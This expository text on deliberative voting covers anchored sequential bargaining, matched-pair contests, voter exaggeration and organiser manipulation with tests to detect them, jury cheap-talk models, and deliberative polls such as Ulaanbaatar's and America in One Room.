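In the basic model, the current proposal matters only as the fallback. In practice, it may also affect what people are willing to ask for. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (Tu and Goel, 2026) gives the example of a research lab where the professor writes the first draft of a shared rule and pairs of students then revise it. Large edits take effort and may seem confrontational, so students may ask for less than they want.

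Tu and Goel model this on a line. Before bargaining, each member of the pair moves their stated position a fraction $h$ of the way towards the current proposal. The new result is then

$$(1-h)\times\text{median} + h\times\text{current proposal},$$

where the median is the bargain the pair would have reached without anchoring. With $h = 0.5$, the pairs in the library example go from 60 to 50, then to 40, and stay at 40 in the third round. Without anchoring they had reached 30.

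Anchoring slows the process but makes the later results steadier, because no single pair can move the proposal far. Tu and Goel prove that, for every distribution of voters on the line, the long-run expected social cost never rises as anchoring gets stronger. The table applies their bounds to three anchoring strengths.

| Anchoring strength $h$ | Rounds that always suffice to bring the starting point's average effect below 1% of the line | Long-run distortion, voters spread evenly | Long-run distortion, worst case |
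|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 1.04 to 1.06 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 1.01 | 1.21 |

Strong anchoring doesn't improve the worst case, because it gathers the results around a point that may not be the best one. Tu and Goel call this point the *deliberative fixed point*, the position from which the next pair moves the proposal neither left nor right on average. If voters are spread symmetrically, it is the median voter's ideal, which is also the best outcome. But suppose 70.7% of voters are at 0 and 29.3% are at 1. The best outcome is 0, and the fixed point is at about 0.15. Without anchoring, the result is at 1 about 15% of the time and otherwise at 0. With strong anchoring, it is nearly always close to 0.15. The average cost is the same, although a town might well prefer the steadier version.

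Tu and Goel also calculated the long-run results numerically for an evenly spread population and five others, some symmetric and some lopsided, at 100 anchoring strengths from 0 to 0.99. In all six, stronger anchoring meant slower convergence, more concentrated results and lower distortion. These calculations don't test how people behave. The model's assumption that the pull grows in proportion to distance comes from experiments on individual estimates. The model also gives everybody the same anchoring strength, although students surely differ in how much a professor's draft influences them.

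The long-run result is little reassurance to an organiser who plans nine rounds. Suppose voters are spread evenly, the first draft is at one end of the line, and $h$ is 0.9. By Tu and Goel's formulas, the expected distortion after nine rounds is still between 1.30 and 1.41, compared with about 1.14 without anchoring. In this case, the person who writes the first draft has more influence than any pair. The organiser can choose that person at random and present the draft as one voter's suggestion instead of an official plan. Asking both members of each pair for their ideal before they see the current proposal might also reduce anchoring.

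### Where this design fits

The theory best fits quantities such as opening hours, fees and speed limits, because they lie on a line. But these are also the cases where bargaining is least needed. If people can name their ideal number, the organiser can ask everyone and take the median, which has distortion 1. Even the median of 19 randomly chosen voters has a worst-case expected ratio of only about 1.09, compared with 1.22 for nine rounds of bargaining by the same number of people. Pairing people is worthwhile only if they find it hard to name a number until they have talked it through.

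The same shortcut works for placing a bus stop on a street grid if the organiser takes the middle value in each direction. Bargaining is more useful when the organiser doesn't know which places are feasible, because two residents may know that one corner floods and that the next has room for a shelter.

Dividing money among projects is probably the most natural use of this method, although the possible budgets do not form a median graph. If three voters each want all the money for a different project, no single budget lies between every pair of them. When every voter wants to fund just one project, Fain and colleagues prove that the long-run distortion is at most 4/3. In *Low Sample Complexity Participatory Budgeting*, Goyal, Sakshuwong and colleagues (2023) also allow voters to want mixed budgets. They study one round of bargaining between two random voters, with a third voter's budget as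 the fallback, and prove that the distortion is at most 1.66 and can be as high as 1.38. Adopting one random voter's budget has distortion 2, and so does the best fixed way of blending two voters' budgets. They leave open what the distortion is after many rounds.

The fallback also affects who gets what. Suppose one voter wants all the money for the gym and the other wants it all for the library. The fallback is the current proposal, which gives 60% to the gym and 40% to scholarships. Nash's solution gives the gym 80% and the library 20%. The gym's supporter does better because the fallback was closer to their ideal. Scholarships get nothing because neither voter wanted them. A later pair can restore that funding, so the organiser should avoid stopping after very few rounds.

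Bargaining fails when the town has to choose from a fixed list of two sites with nothing in between. Two people who disagree can't find an option they both prefer to the fallback, so only pairs who already agree can change it. In Ye's committee of 99, sequential deliberation would therefore elect X about 51% of the time and Y about 49%, regardless of which side had more at stake. Head-to-head contests with matched pairs do take the stakes into account, at least if pairs follow the averaging model. The bound of 1.208 doesn't apply to this committee, because some members' ideal points are not among the options.

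An organiser can also use the two designs one after the other. Several chains of pairs could each write one proposal, starting from different voters' ideals. The town would then have a short list of options that nobody had to invent alone, and could choose among them with head-to-head contests.

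## Testing for manipulation and error

The guarantees for matched pairs assume that every ballot is true and that every pair adds up its members' real distances. Four things can go wrong:

- A voter submits a false ranking.
- A voter gives a false account of their stakes in a conversation.
- The organiser chooses the pairs, or the list of options, to help a favourite.
- A pair makes an honest mistake.

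The distortion proofs cover only one of these, the choice of pairs. If voters lie, the bounds hold for the preferences they pretend to have, and the outcome may be much worse by their real preferences.

### False rankings

Under majority rule with two options, a voter who votes for the option they like less can only help it win. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that no reasonable deterministic rule is this safe with three or more options. Their theorem covers deterministic rules that accept any ranking from any voter and under which at least three options can win. If such a rule is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, then it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite among the options that can win is chosen whatever the others submit.

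Plurality Veto, the Copeland rule and the weighted uncovered set are therefore all open to manipulation. In the earlier library example, two voters rank the sites A, B, C, one ranks them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. B beats both other sites by 3 votes to 2. Suppose one of the last two voters submits C, A, B instead. A now beats B by 3 to 2, so every site has one win, and a tie-break that favours C gives that voter their first choice.

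The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies under the distance model, because every collection of rankings fits some set of distances. It also applies when voters talk to their partners, because Gibbard proved his version for any procedure in which the participants' actions determine the result, and talking is one such action.

A conversation can still make it harder for a lie to succeed. With the voters at the positions given earlier, every pair that could form over A and B supports B. At a weight of 1, B would beat A by 4 points to 3 despite the false ranking. The liar would also have to convince a partner that A matters enormously to them, when it is the site they like least.

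The theorem doesn't cover lotteries. If the organiser draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice, voters can only hurt themselves by submitting a false first choice, so the method is strategyproof. Its average distortion is below 3 for any number of options. An organiser whose main worry is lying can therefore get this guarantee without any conversations, though it holds only on average.

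The theorem also shows only that a voter can gain by lying for some set of ballots. It doesn't show that such ballots are common, or that a voter would know enough about the other voters to find a lie that works.

With only two options, matching can be manipulated in a way that majority rule can't, because a false vote changes who talks to whom. In one example, option A is at 0 and option B is at 1, with one voter at 0, two at 0.4 and three at 0.9. If everyone votes honestly, the pair that includes the voter at 0 supports A and the other two pairs support B. B wins 5 points to 4 under every maximum matching.

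Now one of the voters at 0.4 registers as a supporter of B. The votes are 2 to 4, and there are only two pairs. With random pairing, the liar has a one in four chance of meeting the other voter at 0.4. Both of them really prefer A, so their pair supports it, and the contest ends 4 to 4. If a coin toss settles ties, the lie raises A's chance of winning from zero to one in eight.

The gain is small because the false vote cuts A's margin by two points. The liar recovers one point by leaving a pair that would have supported B, and two more by turning another voter's pair towards A. When A already has a good chance of winning, the same trick tends to backfire. With two voters at 0, three at 0.4 and three at 0.9, A wins 90% of the time if everyone is honest, but only 75% if one of the voters at 0.4 registers for B.

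### Exaggerating in conversation

Voting honestly but exaggerating how much the outcome matters takes much less planning. In the five-voter example, three supporters of A are at 0.4 and two supporters of B are at 0.9, and honest pairs elect B by 4 points to 3. If one supporter of A pretends to be at 0, the partner at 0.9 believes that the pair's total distance is 0.9 to A and 1.1 to B, so the pair supports A. A then wins by 4 points to 3, although its real social cost is 1.5 times B's.

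With three supporters of A and two pairs, random pairing gives the exaggerator a two in three chance of having a partner. Exaggerating carries no other risk. With two options, claiming a stronger preference can only move the pair towards the option the voter wants, so a selfish voter whose partner believes them should always claim the maximum.

If everyone does this, every pair consists of one voter who seems to be at A and one who seems to be at B, so every pair ties. When ties count half for each option, the pairs cancel out and the result is the same as in an ordinary majority vote. Nuñez and Laslier found much the same for grades in large elections.

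A larger lead gives some protection against exaggeration. In the first version of Ye's committee, Y wins by 98 points to 50. A mild supporter of X who claims the maximum can at best tie with a partner who is exactly at Y. If ties count half each, X wins only if all 49 of its paired supporters exaggerate, and then by 74.5 to 73.5. If all 49 exaggerate and the organiser instead settles each tie with a coin toss, X wins about 56% of the time.

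Exaggeration does the most harm when only one side does it. Suppose 34 of 100 voters barely prefer A but tell their partners that an A win is vital to them. The other 66 are at 0.99, almost exactly at B, and tell the truth. A wins all 34 conversations and takes the contest by 68 points to 66, although its social cost is about 4.7 times B's.

| What happens in the conversations | Worst-case ratio with two options and $w = 1$ |
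|---|---|
| Every pair weighs its members' true stakes | 2 |
| Everyone claims the maximum, and ties count half each | 3 |
| One side exaggerates, or pairs err in one option's favour | 5 |

The last figure follows from the earlier limit on small groups. The winner has at least a third of the individual votes however the conversations go, and at that share majority rule's ceiling of $2/p - 1$ is 5. With more than two options and the recommended settings, an option that wins every conversation can pass the direct test with a quarter of the votes. If those wins are all false, its cost can be seven times its rival's.

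If only one side exaggerates, the honest side can end up worse off than in a plain vote. This gives honest voters a reason to exaggerate too, even if they would rather not.

### How many mistakes the bound can absorb

An honest mistake has the same effect on the count as a successful lie. For two options, the earlier proof shows what a given number of mistakes can do. The winner's votes and pair wins add up to at least two-thirds of the electorate. If a share $e$ of the electorate consists of pair wins that should have gone the other way, the organiser can subtract them and still apply the bound:

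$$\frac{\text{social cost of the winner}}{\text{social cost of the other option}} \le \frac{2}{2/3 - e} - 1.$$

In an electorate of 100, five mistakes in the winner's favour raise the ceiling from 2 to 2.24. Raising it to 3, which is what an ordinary vote guarantees, would take nearly 17 such mistakes. Since 100 voters form at most 50 pairs, about a third of the pairs would have to be wrong in the winner's favour.

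Mistakes that fall evenly on both sides do less damage. With 60 voters at 0.4 and 40 at 0.9, every pair should support B. If each pair has the same chance of erring, B still gets more points on average when that chance is below 25%. Confusion and bad luck might well produce such errors, but deference to senior colleagues probably wouldn't, since the seniors may be mostly on one side.

Researchers use "robust" in several senses here, none of which involves deliberate lying. Munagala and colleagues use the word for results that hold whichever maximum matching the organiser forms. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* uses it for the finding that small groups help under more than one model of how they decide. Ye's bound for small errors in the shares also covers mistakes by pairs if those mistakes change the shares only slightly.

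### An organiser with a favourite

An organiser who knows how strongly people feel can sometimes decide the winner by choosing who is paired with whom. In one example, option A is at 0 on a scale and option B is at 1. Two voters, at 0.05 and 0.45, prefer A, and three voters, at 0.525, 0.525 and 0.9, prefer B.

| Pairs | What they support | Points for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 with 0.9, and 0.45 with 0.525 | Both support A | 4–3 |
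| 0.45 with 0.9, and 0.05 with 0.525 | One supports B, the other A | 3–4 |

Both are maximum matchings, and every participant is honest. The guarantee holds for every maximum matching, so if each option can win this way, neither can have more than twice the social cost of the other. Here the social costs are 2.45 for A and 2.55 for B, so the choice of pairs matters little to the group as a whole, though it matters a great deal to anyone who cares which option wins.

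In a group this small, the organiser can avoid choosing a matching by holding all six possible conversations between opponents. Five of the six pairs support A. Munagala and colleagues show that A's average number of wins over all maximum matchings equals the number of pairs in one matching times the fraction of possible pairs that support A, which here is 2 × 5/6 = 1.67. A then wins 3.67 points to 3.33. Ye's committee would need 2,450 conversations, so larger groups need a random draw.

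The draw has to be public, because nobody can tell from a list of pairs whether they were drawn at random. The organiser could first publish a numbered list of participants, with the side each has registered for, and then feed a number from a later lottery drawing into a published program. Anyone could rerun the program and get the same pairs.

Random pairing is also important because the advice is to ask people privately, before they meet, how much the choice matters to them. Those ratings are useful for checking the result, but they would also give a dishonest organiser the information needed to rig the pairs. Someone other than the organiser should hold them until the conversations are over.

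Control of the list of options gives an organiser more power than control of the pairs. In the three-voter majority cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. An organiser who can drop one option before an ordinary vote chooses which two compete, and so can elect any of the three. Conversations sometimes remove this opportunity. If each voter is at distances 1, 2 and 3 from their first, second and third choices, every pair of voters who disagree supports the option that the outnumbered voter prefers. At $w = 1$ every contest then ends in a 2–2 tie, which is the correct result because the three options have equal social costs.

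No voting rule can detect that the best option is missing. Suppose the organiser leaves the park off the list in the village where every pair has a private scheme. Every listed option then has the same social cost, almost three times the park's, so whichever one wins counts as optimal among those listed. Open nominations with a published closing date are the obvious protection.

### What game theory predicts about talk before a vote

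In the calculations above, partners believe whatever they hear. Game theorists ask what people would say if they expected others to talk strategically. They usually study juries, whose members agree that the guilty should be convicted but differ in how much evidence they want before convicting. They call talk *cheap* if speaking doesn't itself make the speaker worse off and nobody can check what is said.

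*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006) gives an example with three jurors. Each receives a private clue that points to guilt or innocence and is right with probability $p$. Cautious jurors want to convict only if all three clues point to guilt, while severe jurors want to convict if at least one does. No juror knows the others' types. All three announce their clues at the same time, truthfully or not, and then vote.

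If a conviction needs all three votes, a severe juror whose clue points to innocence does better by lying about it. Her announcement makes a difference only if the other two clues both point to guilt and at least one of the other jurors is cautious, and in that situation she wants a conviction. The lie is also safe, because she can block the conviction with her own vote if the other announcements make her prefer an acquittal.

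Under majority rule the same lie can backfire:

- If both of the others are cautious and have clues that point to guilt, the lie gets her the conviction she wants.
- If both are severe and have clues that point to innocence, the lie leads them to convict a defendant whom nobody has evidence against, and she can't stop them.

Let $q$ be the probability that a juror is cautious. Telling the truth is best for her if the harmful case is at least as likely as the helpful one:

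$$(1-q)^2\left[p^3+(1-p)^3\right]\ \ge\ q^2\,p(1-p).$$

The same condition applies to a cautious juror whose clue points to guilt, with $q$ and $1-q$ swapped. If clues are right 80% of the time, both types of juror tell the truth when $q$ is between about 36% and 64%. If clues are right only 60% of the time, the range shrinks to between 48% and 52%. Better evidence encourages honesty because a juror whose clue points to innocence has more reason to expect that the others' clues do too.

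Austen-Smith and Feddersen's general theorem is that under unanimity, full honesty in debate is an equilibrium only if the members would always agree once they had shared everything they know. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees which way a piece of evidence points, that some evidence would convince them all, and that nobody backs one option regardless of the evidence. These assumptions make honesty easier, which makes the negative result more discouraging. They also cite Peter Coughlan's result that full sharing fails under every voting rule if members know their preferences differ. They conclude that asking people to declare their biases before a debate works against an honest exchange of information.

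This is a problem for pairs of opponents, because two people who must give a joint answer are a committee of two under unanimity, and the organiser has told them that they disagree. The closest model is in *Communication and Voting with Double-Sided Information* (Doraszelski, Gerardi and Squintani, 2003), in which two people talk and then vote. In that model, they share only some of their information, but talking still helps.

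Other models give similar results. *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) finds that honest talk is an equilibrium only if people of every type are optimistic that most of the group shares their type. Nobody paired with a known opponent can be optimistic about that. *Communication compatible voting rules* (2013) finds that people will generally share everything they know only if their preferences differ very little. Van Weelden's *Deliberation Rules and Voting* (2008) finds that honesty is even harder to sustain when people speak in turn, as they do in real conversations.

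But the jury models are about facts that bear on a shared goal. They apply well when Carol knows that the site for X floods every winter and has to decide whether to tell Dan. They are harder to apply to claims about how much each voter has at stake. If Carol wants X, Dan wants Y, and each cares only about getting their way, whatever helps one of them hurts the other. If saying "this matters enormously to me" could persuade a partner, everyone would say it, and it would soon stop working.

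The averaging model therefore depends on something these theories leave out, such as Carol caring what happens to Dan, disliking lying to his face, or being able to check what he tells her. The organiser can help most with checking, by inviting people to bring evidence of how each option would affect them. For example, someone could bring a bus timetable showing a two-hour journey to the proposed hospital, which is harder to fake than looking worried.

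### Does the voting rule still matter?

The choice of voting rule may matter less when people can talk before they vote. In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) compare rules that require different numbers of votes to convict in juries of three or more. They prove that once jurors can talk, all the rules except the two unanimity rules have the same set of equilibrium outcomes.

If jurors can reach an outcome under one of these rules, they can reach it under another by settling the verdict in discussion and then all voting for it. No single juror can change a unanimous result by voting differently, so nobody has a reason to. The number of votes required doesn't change how jurors' statements in the discussion affect the verdict, so it doesn't change whether they are honest. Unanimity allows fewer outcomes because one juror can block a verdict.

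The result also holds for more than two options and for any rule under which one dissenter cannot overturn a choice everyone else agrees on, including plurality voting and the Borda rule. Matching should also meet this condition in all but the smallest groups, since a lone dissenter gets at most two points at $w = 1$.

The deliberation weight and the threshold still matter. Gerardi and Yariv describe a jury of twelve with no private information, in which nine members want to acquit and three want to convict. Any verdict is an equilibrium under the intermediate rules, because a single vote never changes a unanimous result. But if jurors refuse to vote against their own preference, the jury convicts when three votes are enough to convict and acquits when the rule requires four or more, whether or not the jurors talk first.

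They restore the equivalence by assuming that other people's information could change any juror's mind. This is plausible for a jury, and for voters still learning about two designs for a library, but much less so for a long-running dispute over a bypass, where people simply want different things. In that kind of dispute, the winner still depends on how the organiser counts votes and pair outcomes.

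### Why people are more honest than they need to be

In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) tested these ideas in the laboratory. They varied whether group members had common or conflicting interests, whether members could talk before voting, and whether a decision required a simple majority, two-thirds or unanimity.

Without discussion, the three rules produced significantly different outcomes, in the directions that theory predicts. Discussion shrank these differences considerably and made decisions more efficient under every rule. Participants mostly messaged the whole group and consistently revealed what they privately knew.

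The theory of equivalent rules allows this result but doesn't predict it, since the same rules also have equilibria in which discussion conveys no information. The honesty is even more surprising under the theory of unanimity, because some participants could have gained by hiding what they knew. Gerardi and Yariv also describe an earlier experiment by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey in which participants tended to reveal their information in a straw poll, but less fully than the theory predicted.

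The reason people are honest matters a lot. *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* (Le Quement and Marcin, 2020) compared two explanations, that people care about the others in the group and that many don't think through the strategic possibilities. The results fitted a model in which people differ in how sophisticated their reasoning is.

If that is right, an organiser shouldn't count on voters staying honest, and the method could work less well in its fifth year than in its first. People who tell the truth because lying hasn't occurred to them may start lying once a campaign hands out a leaflet explaining that pairs side with whoever seems more desperate. Honesty that comes from concern for the partner would probably last longer, and meeting face to face may encourage it more than exchanging messages in a laboratory does.

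The participants in these experiments, like those in the visual tasks described earlier, held private information about a fact. Nobody has shown that people are as honest about how much they stand to lose as they are about facts of this kind.

### Tests before the vote

The experiment proposed earlier, in which the members of a pair have conflicting stakes of €2 and €8, can also test for manipulation. In a random half of the pairs, the organiser would privately tell the €2 member that exaggeration tends to work. Suppose the other pairs choose the €8 member's option 80% of the time. With about 140 pairs in each half, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65% among the coached pairs. If coaching one side has an effect that large, the organiser should expect a determined campaign to discover the tactic too.

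The organiser should also rehearse the count with invented electorates, including the ones above. A rehearsal shows whether the software handles ties and deadlocks as announced. It also shows how many false pair outcomes it takes to change a close result.

Before anyone registers a preference, the organiser should publish the options, the deliberation weight, the threshold, the tie-breaks and the method for drawing pairs.

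### Tests after the vote

**The organiser can count how many pair outcomes would have to be wrong to change the winner.** Moving one outcome from the winner to its rival changes the margin by $2w$ points, or two points at $w = 1$. At that weight, one false outcome would change the winner in the five-voter example. In Ye's committee, Y leads by 48 points, so 25 of the 49 pairs would have to be wrong. The organiser can publish this number with the result, much as election officials publish a majority.

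Recounting the votes with slightly different deliberation weights shows whether the choice of weight changed the winner. If it did, people should know that the result depended on that choice.

One test compares each pair's decision with its members' private ratings. Pairs should usually support the option preferred by the member who rated the choice as more important. If stakes played no part, this would happen in about half the pairs. With 49 pairs, chance alone would produce a count of 32 or more only about 2% of the time. A count near 25 suggests that the conversations did not measure stakes in the way the theorems assume.

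The same arithmetic can test whether people of a particular age, seniority or fluency win too often. If the senior member's option wins in 35 of 49 pairs, and the senior members didn't rate the choice as more important than their partners did, deference is a likely explanation.

After the conversation, each person can privately **report how much their partner said the choice mattered**, using the scale the partner used beforehand. Some mismatch between the reports and the partners' own ratings is normal, because people misjudge each other and learn things as they talk. If the reports about A's supporters are far above those supporters' own ratings, but the reports about B's supporters are not, A's supporters have probably been exaggerating, and one-sided exaggeration can do the most harm.

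If two people whom the organiser paired as opponents both say afterwards that they prefer the same option, their reasons can help show whether one of them was persuaded or had registered a false vote. "She told me about the flooding" describes persuasion, but "We agreed from the start" is a reason to look more closely.

None of these checks proves that a particular person lied, so the organiser shouldn't use them to discard individual pairs, which would let whoever runs the checks choose the winner. It is fairer to draw new pairs and repeat the conversations for that contest, or to count only the ballots. The organiser should announce in advance which findings will lead to each response, because the losing side will probably want another draw once the result is known.

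## Polling again after people have talked

The theorems about matching assume that views stay fixed, but the organisers of a deliberative poll expect people to change their minds. The political scientist James Fishkin first described this kind of poll in 1988. Its purpose is to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly.

### The steps of a deliberative poll

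1. The organisers draw a random sample of the population, and the people in it fill in a questionnaire, as in an ordinary opinion poll.
2. The participants receive briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal. A committee whose members disagree about the issue checks the materials beforehand.
3. The participants meet, usually for a weekend, and discuss the proposals in small groups drawn at random. A moderator makes sure that each group covers the arguments on every side and that nobody dominates.
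4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Group discussions and expert sessions alternate.
5. Everybody fills in the first questionnaire again, in private.

Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without getting the briefing or attending the meeting. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues explain in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that participants never have to reach a joint decision or vote by a show of hands, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group.

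The second set of answers often has no official effect. A writer for Democracy Journal who watched a poll on democratic reform noted that participants filled in surveys instead of voting because no authority was waiting for their judgement.

Mongolia has gone further by using such a poll to order the projects in a legally binding city plan. In December 2015, 317 residents of its capital, Ulaanbaatar, spent two days discussing 14 infrastructure projects, which they rated and ranked before and after. Support for eight of the projects changed significantly, and nearly all of them moved up or down the ranking. The city's plan included all 14, in the order of the final ranking. Better heating for schools came first, and the city soon provided it.

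A February 2017 law then required a deliberative poll before parliament considers any amendment to the constitution. The organisers invited 785 people to the first, held that April, and 669 came. Answers to 10 of the 18 questions changed significantly. Support fell most for a second chamber of parliament and for indirect election of the president, and parliament considered neither, although each was the favourite amendment of one of the two main parties. The second questionnaire helped to remove options from the list, whereas the final ranking in Ulaanbaatar had only settled which projects came first.

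### How a shared line prevents cycles

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a choice between coal, natural gas and wind power, in which coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and costs the most. People who see the issue as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness can place the three on a line in that order.

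A voter's preferences are *single-peaked* on a line if the voter has one favourite and likes other options less the farther they are from it in either direction. Suppose the line runs from coal to gas to wind. Someone who cares mostly about cost might rank coal first, then gas, then wind, while someone who wants a balance might rank gas first, then wind, then coal. No voter with single-peaked preferences on this line ranks gas last, because gas is between the other two.

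If everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line, majorities can't form a cycle. When an odd number of voters are lined up by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. The middle voter and everyone to the left prefer it to any option on its right, and together they form a majority. The same argument works in reverse for options on its left. Removing the winner and repeating the argument gives the runner-up, and so on down to the last option.

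In the three-voter cycle described at the start, each option is some voter's last choice, including whichever one goes in the middle of the line.

List and colleagues also cite a result by Hervé Moulin that electing the middle voter's favourite is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't contradict this, because it covers only voting rules that let voters submit any ranking.

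The earlier argument about majority rule shows that an option that beats every other has at most three times the social cost of the best one. So if discussion made all rankings single-peaked, ordinary head-to-head votes would have the same guarantee of 3 as the matching method, at least for the preferences people hold after the discussion. But single-peakedness alone would not help Ye's committee, because any ranking of two options is single-peaked, and the 50 mild supporters of X would still outvote the other 49.

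### Agreeing on what the issue is about

Unanimity would also prevent cycles, but large groups rarely reach it. In 2003, John Dryzek and Christian List argued that something weaker is enough. People can go on disagreeing about the answer if discussion leads them to agree on what the issue is about, which List calls *meta-agreement*. This happens in three steps:

- People settle on one dimension, such as cost against cleanliness.
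- They place the options in the same order along it.
- Each person picks a favourite and ranks the rest by how far they are from it.

Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, summarises an objection by Ottonelli and Porello, who think this is too demanding. Everyone has to understand the dimension, and each option's place on it, in the same way. The reasons at the two ends must also be mutually exclusive. People in a town arguing about a bypass in terms of noise, traffic, cost and an old orchard could talk for a weekend without finding a single dimension that fits.

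Rankings can also become single-peaked without meta-agreement. List and colleagues point out that people may copy the rankings of politicians they identify with. If the politicians' rankings fit a line, the public's will too. This would prevent cycles just as well, but it wouldn't mean anybody understood the issue better.

### The test on thirteen issues

List and colleagues tested the claim on nine deliberative polls in Texas, New Haven, Britain and Australia, in which people ranked three to five options on thirteen issues. Hundreds of people will hardly ever all fit one line, so the measure is the share who do:

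$$S = \frac{m}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of participants and $m$ is the largest number whose rankings are single-peaked on the same line. With three options and no ties in the rankings, $S$ is always at least two-thirds, because at least one option is the last choice of no more than a third of the voters and can go in the middle. With four options, the minimum is one-third.

On average, $S$ rose by 10 percentage points. The change depended on how much public attention the issue had already received and on how much participants knew by the end. The last two columns of the table divide participants by their scores on factual questions and leave out three Texas polls that had too few such questions.

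| Attention before the poll | Issues | Average $S$ before | Average change, in points | Better-informed participants | Less-informed participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies in Texas, sharing of property taxes around New Haven) | 7 | 49% | +14 | +21 | +13 |
| Moderate (goals for electricity supply in Texas) | 3 | 31% | +12 | +13 | +10 |
| High (Australian head of state, British monarchy, New Haven airport) | 3 | 75% | −0.6 | +8 | −11 |

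The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on sharing property taxes. The four options ranged from full local control to compulsory sharing, so their order was easy to see.

After people talked, agreement on a first choice rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average.

The comparison by knowledge doesn't prove that learning caused the change, since people who end up well informed may differ in other ways. Better evidence that the discussions mattered comes from New Haven, where half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed taxes first. Each half's $S$ on taxes rose mostly or entirely while it was discussing taxes.

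These polls are weaker evidence that discussion removes cycles. On all thirteen issues, some option already beat or tied every other before anyone had talked, so there was no cycle at the top to remove. Simulations by List and colleagues, however, show that cycles become less likely as $S$ rises. The most important result for an organiser is probably that the winning option changed on eight of the thirteen issues, so the choice between counting the first or second set of rankings can change which option wins.

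### When people only half listen

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, used simulations to question the idea that rational discussion prevents cycles. Simulated participants took turns announcing their rankings, and each listener then moved to a ranking between their own and the announced one. Discussion tended to bring rankings closer to a pattern like single-peakedness that also allows ties. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences.

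The bias is a number $b$ between 0 and 1. A listener with ranking $r$ who hears ranking $q$ adopts the ranking $r'$ that minimises

$$b\,d(r,r')^2 + (1-b)\,d(q,r')^2.$$

In the simplest version, the distance $d$ is the number of swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn one ranking into the other. Suppose there are three options and $b$ is 0.8.

- If a listener hears the exact reverse of their own ranking, it is three swaps away. Staying put gives 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and moving by one swap gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. The listener moves.
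- If the announced ranking is two swaps away, staying gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and moving by one swap gives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The listener stays.

So these listeners respond only to people who disagree with them about everything. Suppose the first three speakers announce the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. After each announcement, everyone with the reverse ranking makes one swap, which always produces one of the three announced rankings. The whole group ends up holding only these three rankings, and they form a majority cycle unless more than half the group holds the same one.

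Sahrani repeated the simulations with 51 voters and three options. Below a bias of about 0.73, no cycles remained after discussion. Between about 0.73 and 0.85, discussion could create a cycle, but only when distance was measured by swaps. Under two other measures, all six possible rankings survived at those levels of bias.

It seems odd to assume that people ignore a moderate disagreement but give way to a total one, and many real people would probably do the opposite. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how often real discussions create cycles, but they show that discussion can make group preferences less coherent even if everyone updates their views in an orderly way.

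The order of speaking also matters. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, found that in simulated groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's original ranking was closest, or tied for closest, to the final group ranking in 35–37% of runs. For participants who neither spoke first nor had the most influence, this happened in about 8% of runs. The first speaker's advantage tended to go with larger gains in coherence, so a group's rankings may become more coherent partly because the group has followed the first speaker. Choosing the speaking order by lot at least prevents anyone from deliberately taking that advantage.

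Listeners who move towards a speaker also give the speaker a reason to exaggerate. Sahrani proves that people can gain by announcing false rankings in this model. Suppose one person's true ranking is ABC, everyone else's is BAC, and $b$ is 0.6. If she announces ABC, nobody moves, but if she announces ACB, the others move halfway towards it, to her true ranking, ABC.

In *Iterative Deliberation via Metric Aggregation* (2021), everyone instead moves slightly towards the current winner, the group picks a winner again, and the process repeats. The paper identifies conditions under which this process settles, but the group may not settle on the best option. In the first version of Ye's committee, X wins the first vote by 50 to 49. If all the members keep moving towards X, the final vote will be unanimous, and the earlier ceiling of $2/p - 1$ will fall to 1. But measured by the members' original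 distances, X still has 2.6 times the social cost of Y.

### America in One Room

*America in One Room* was a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. The research organisation NORC recruited 526 registered voters from across the United States and a control group of 844. The participants spent a long weekend in groups of about 13, discussing 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the weekend.

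Fishkin, Siu and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised, meaning that most Democrats and most Republicans took opposite sides and at least 15% of each party chose the end of the scale on their party's side. The two parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26, and on 20 of those the change was significant compared with the control group, whose views hardly moved. The parties came significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals.

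| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 2.68 → 1.35 | 6.82 → 3.51 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.24 → 6.15 | 7.16 → 8.56 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
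| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 2.96 | 8.1 → 7.94 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

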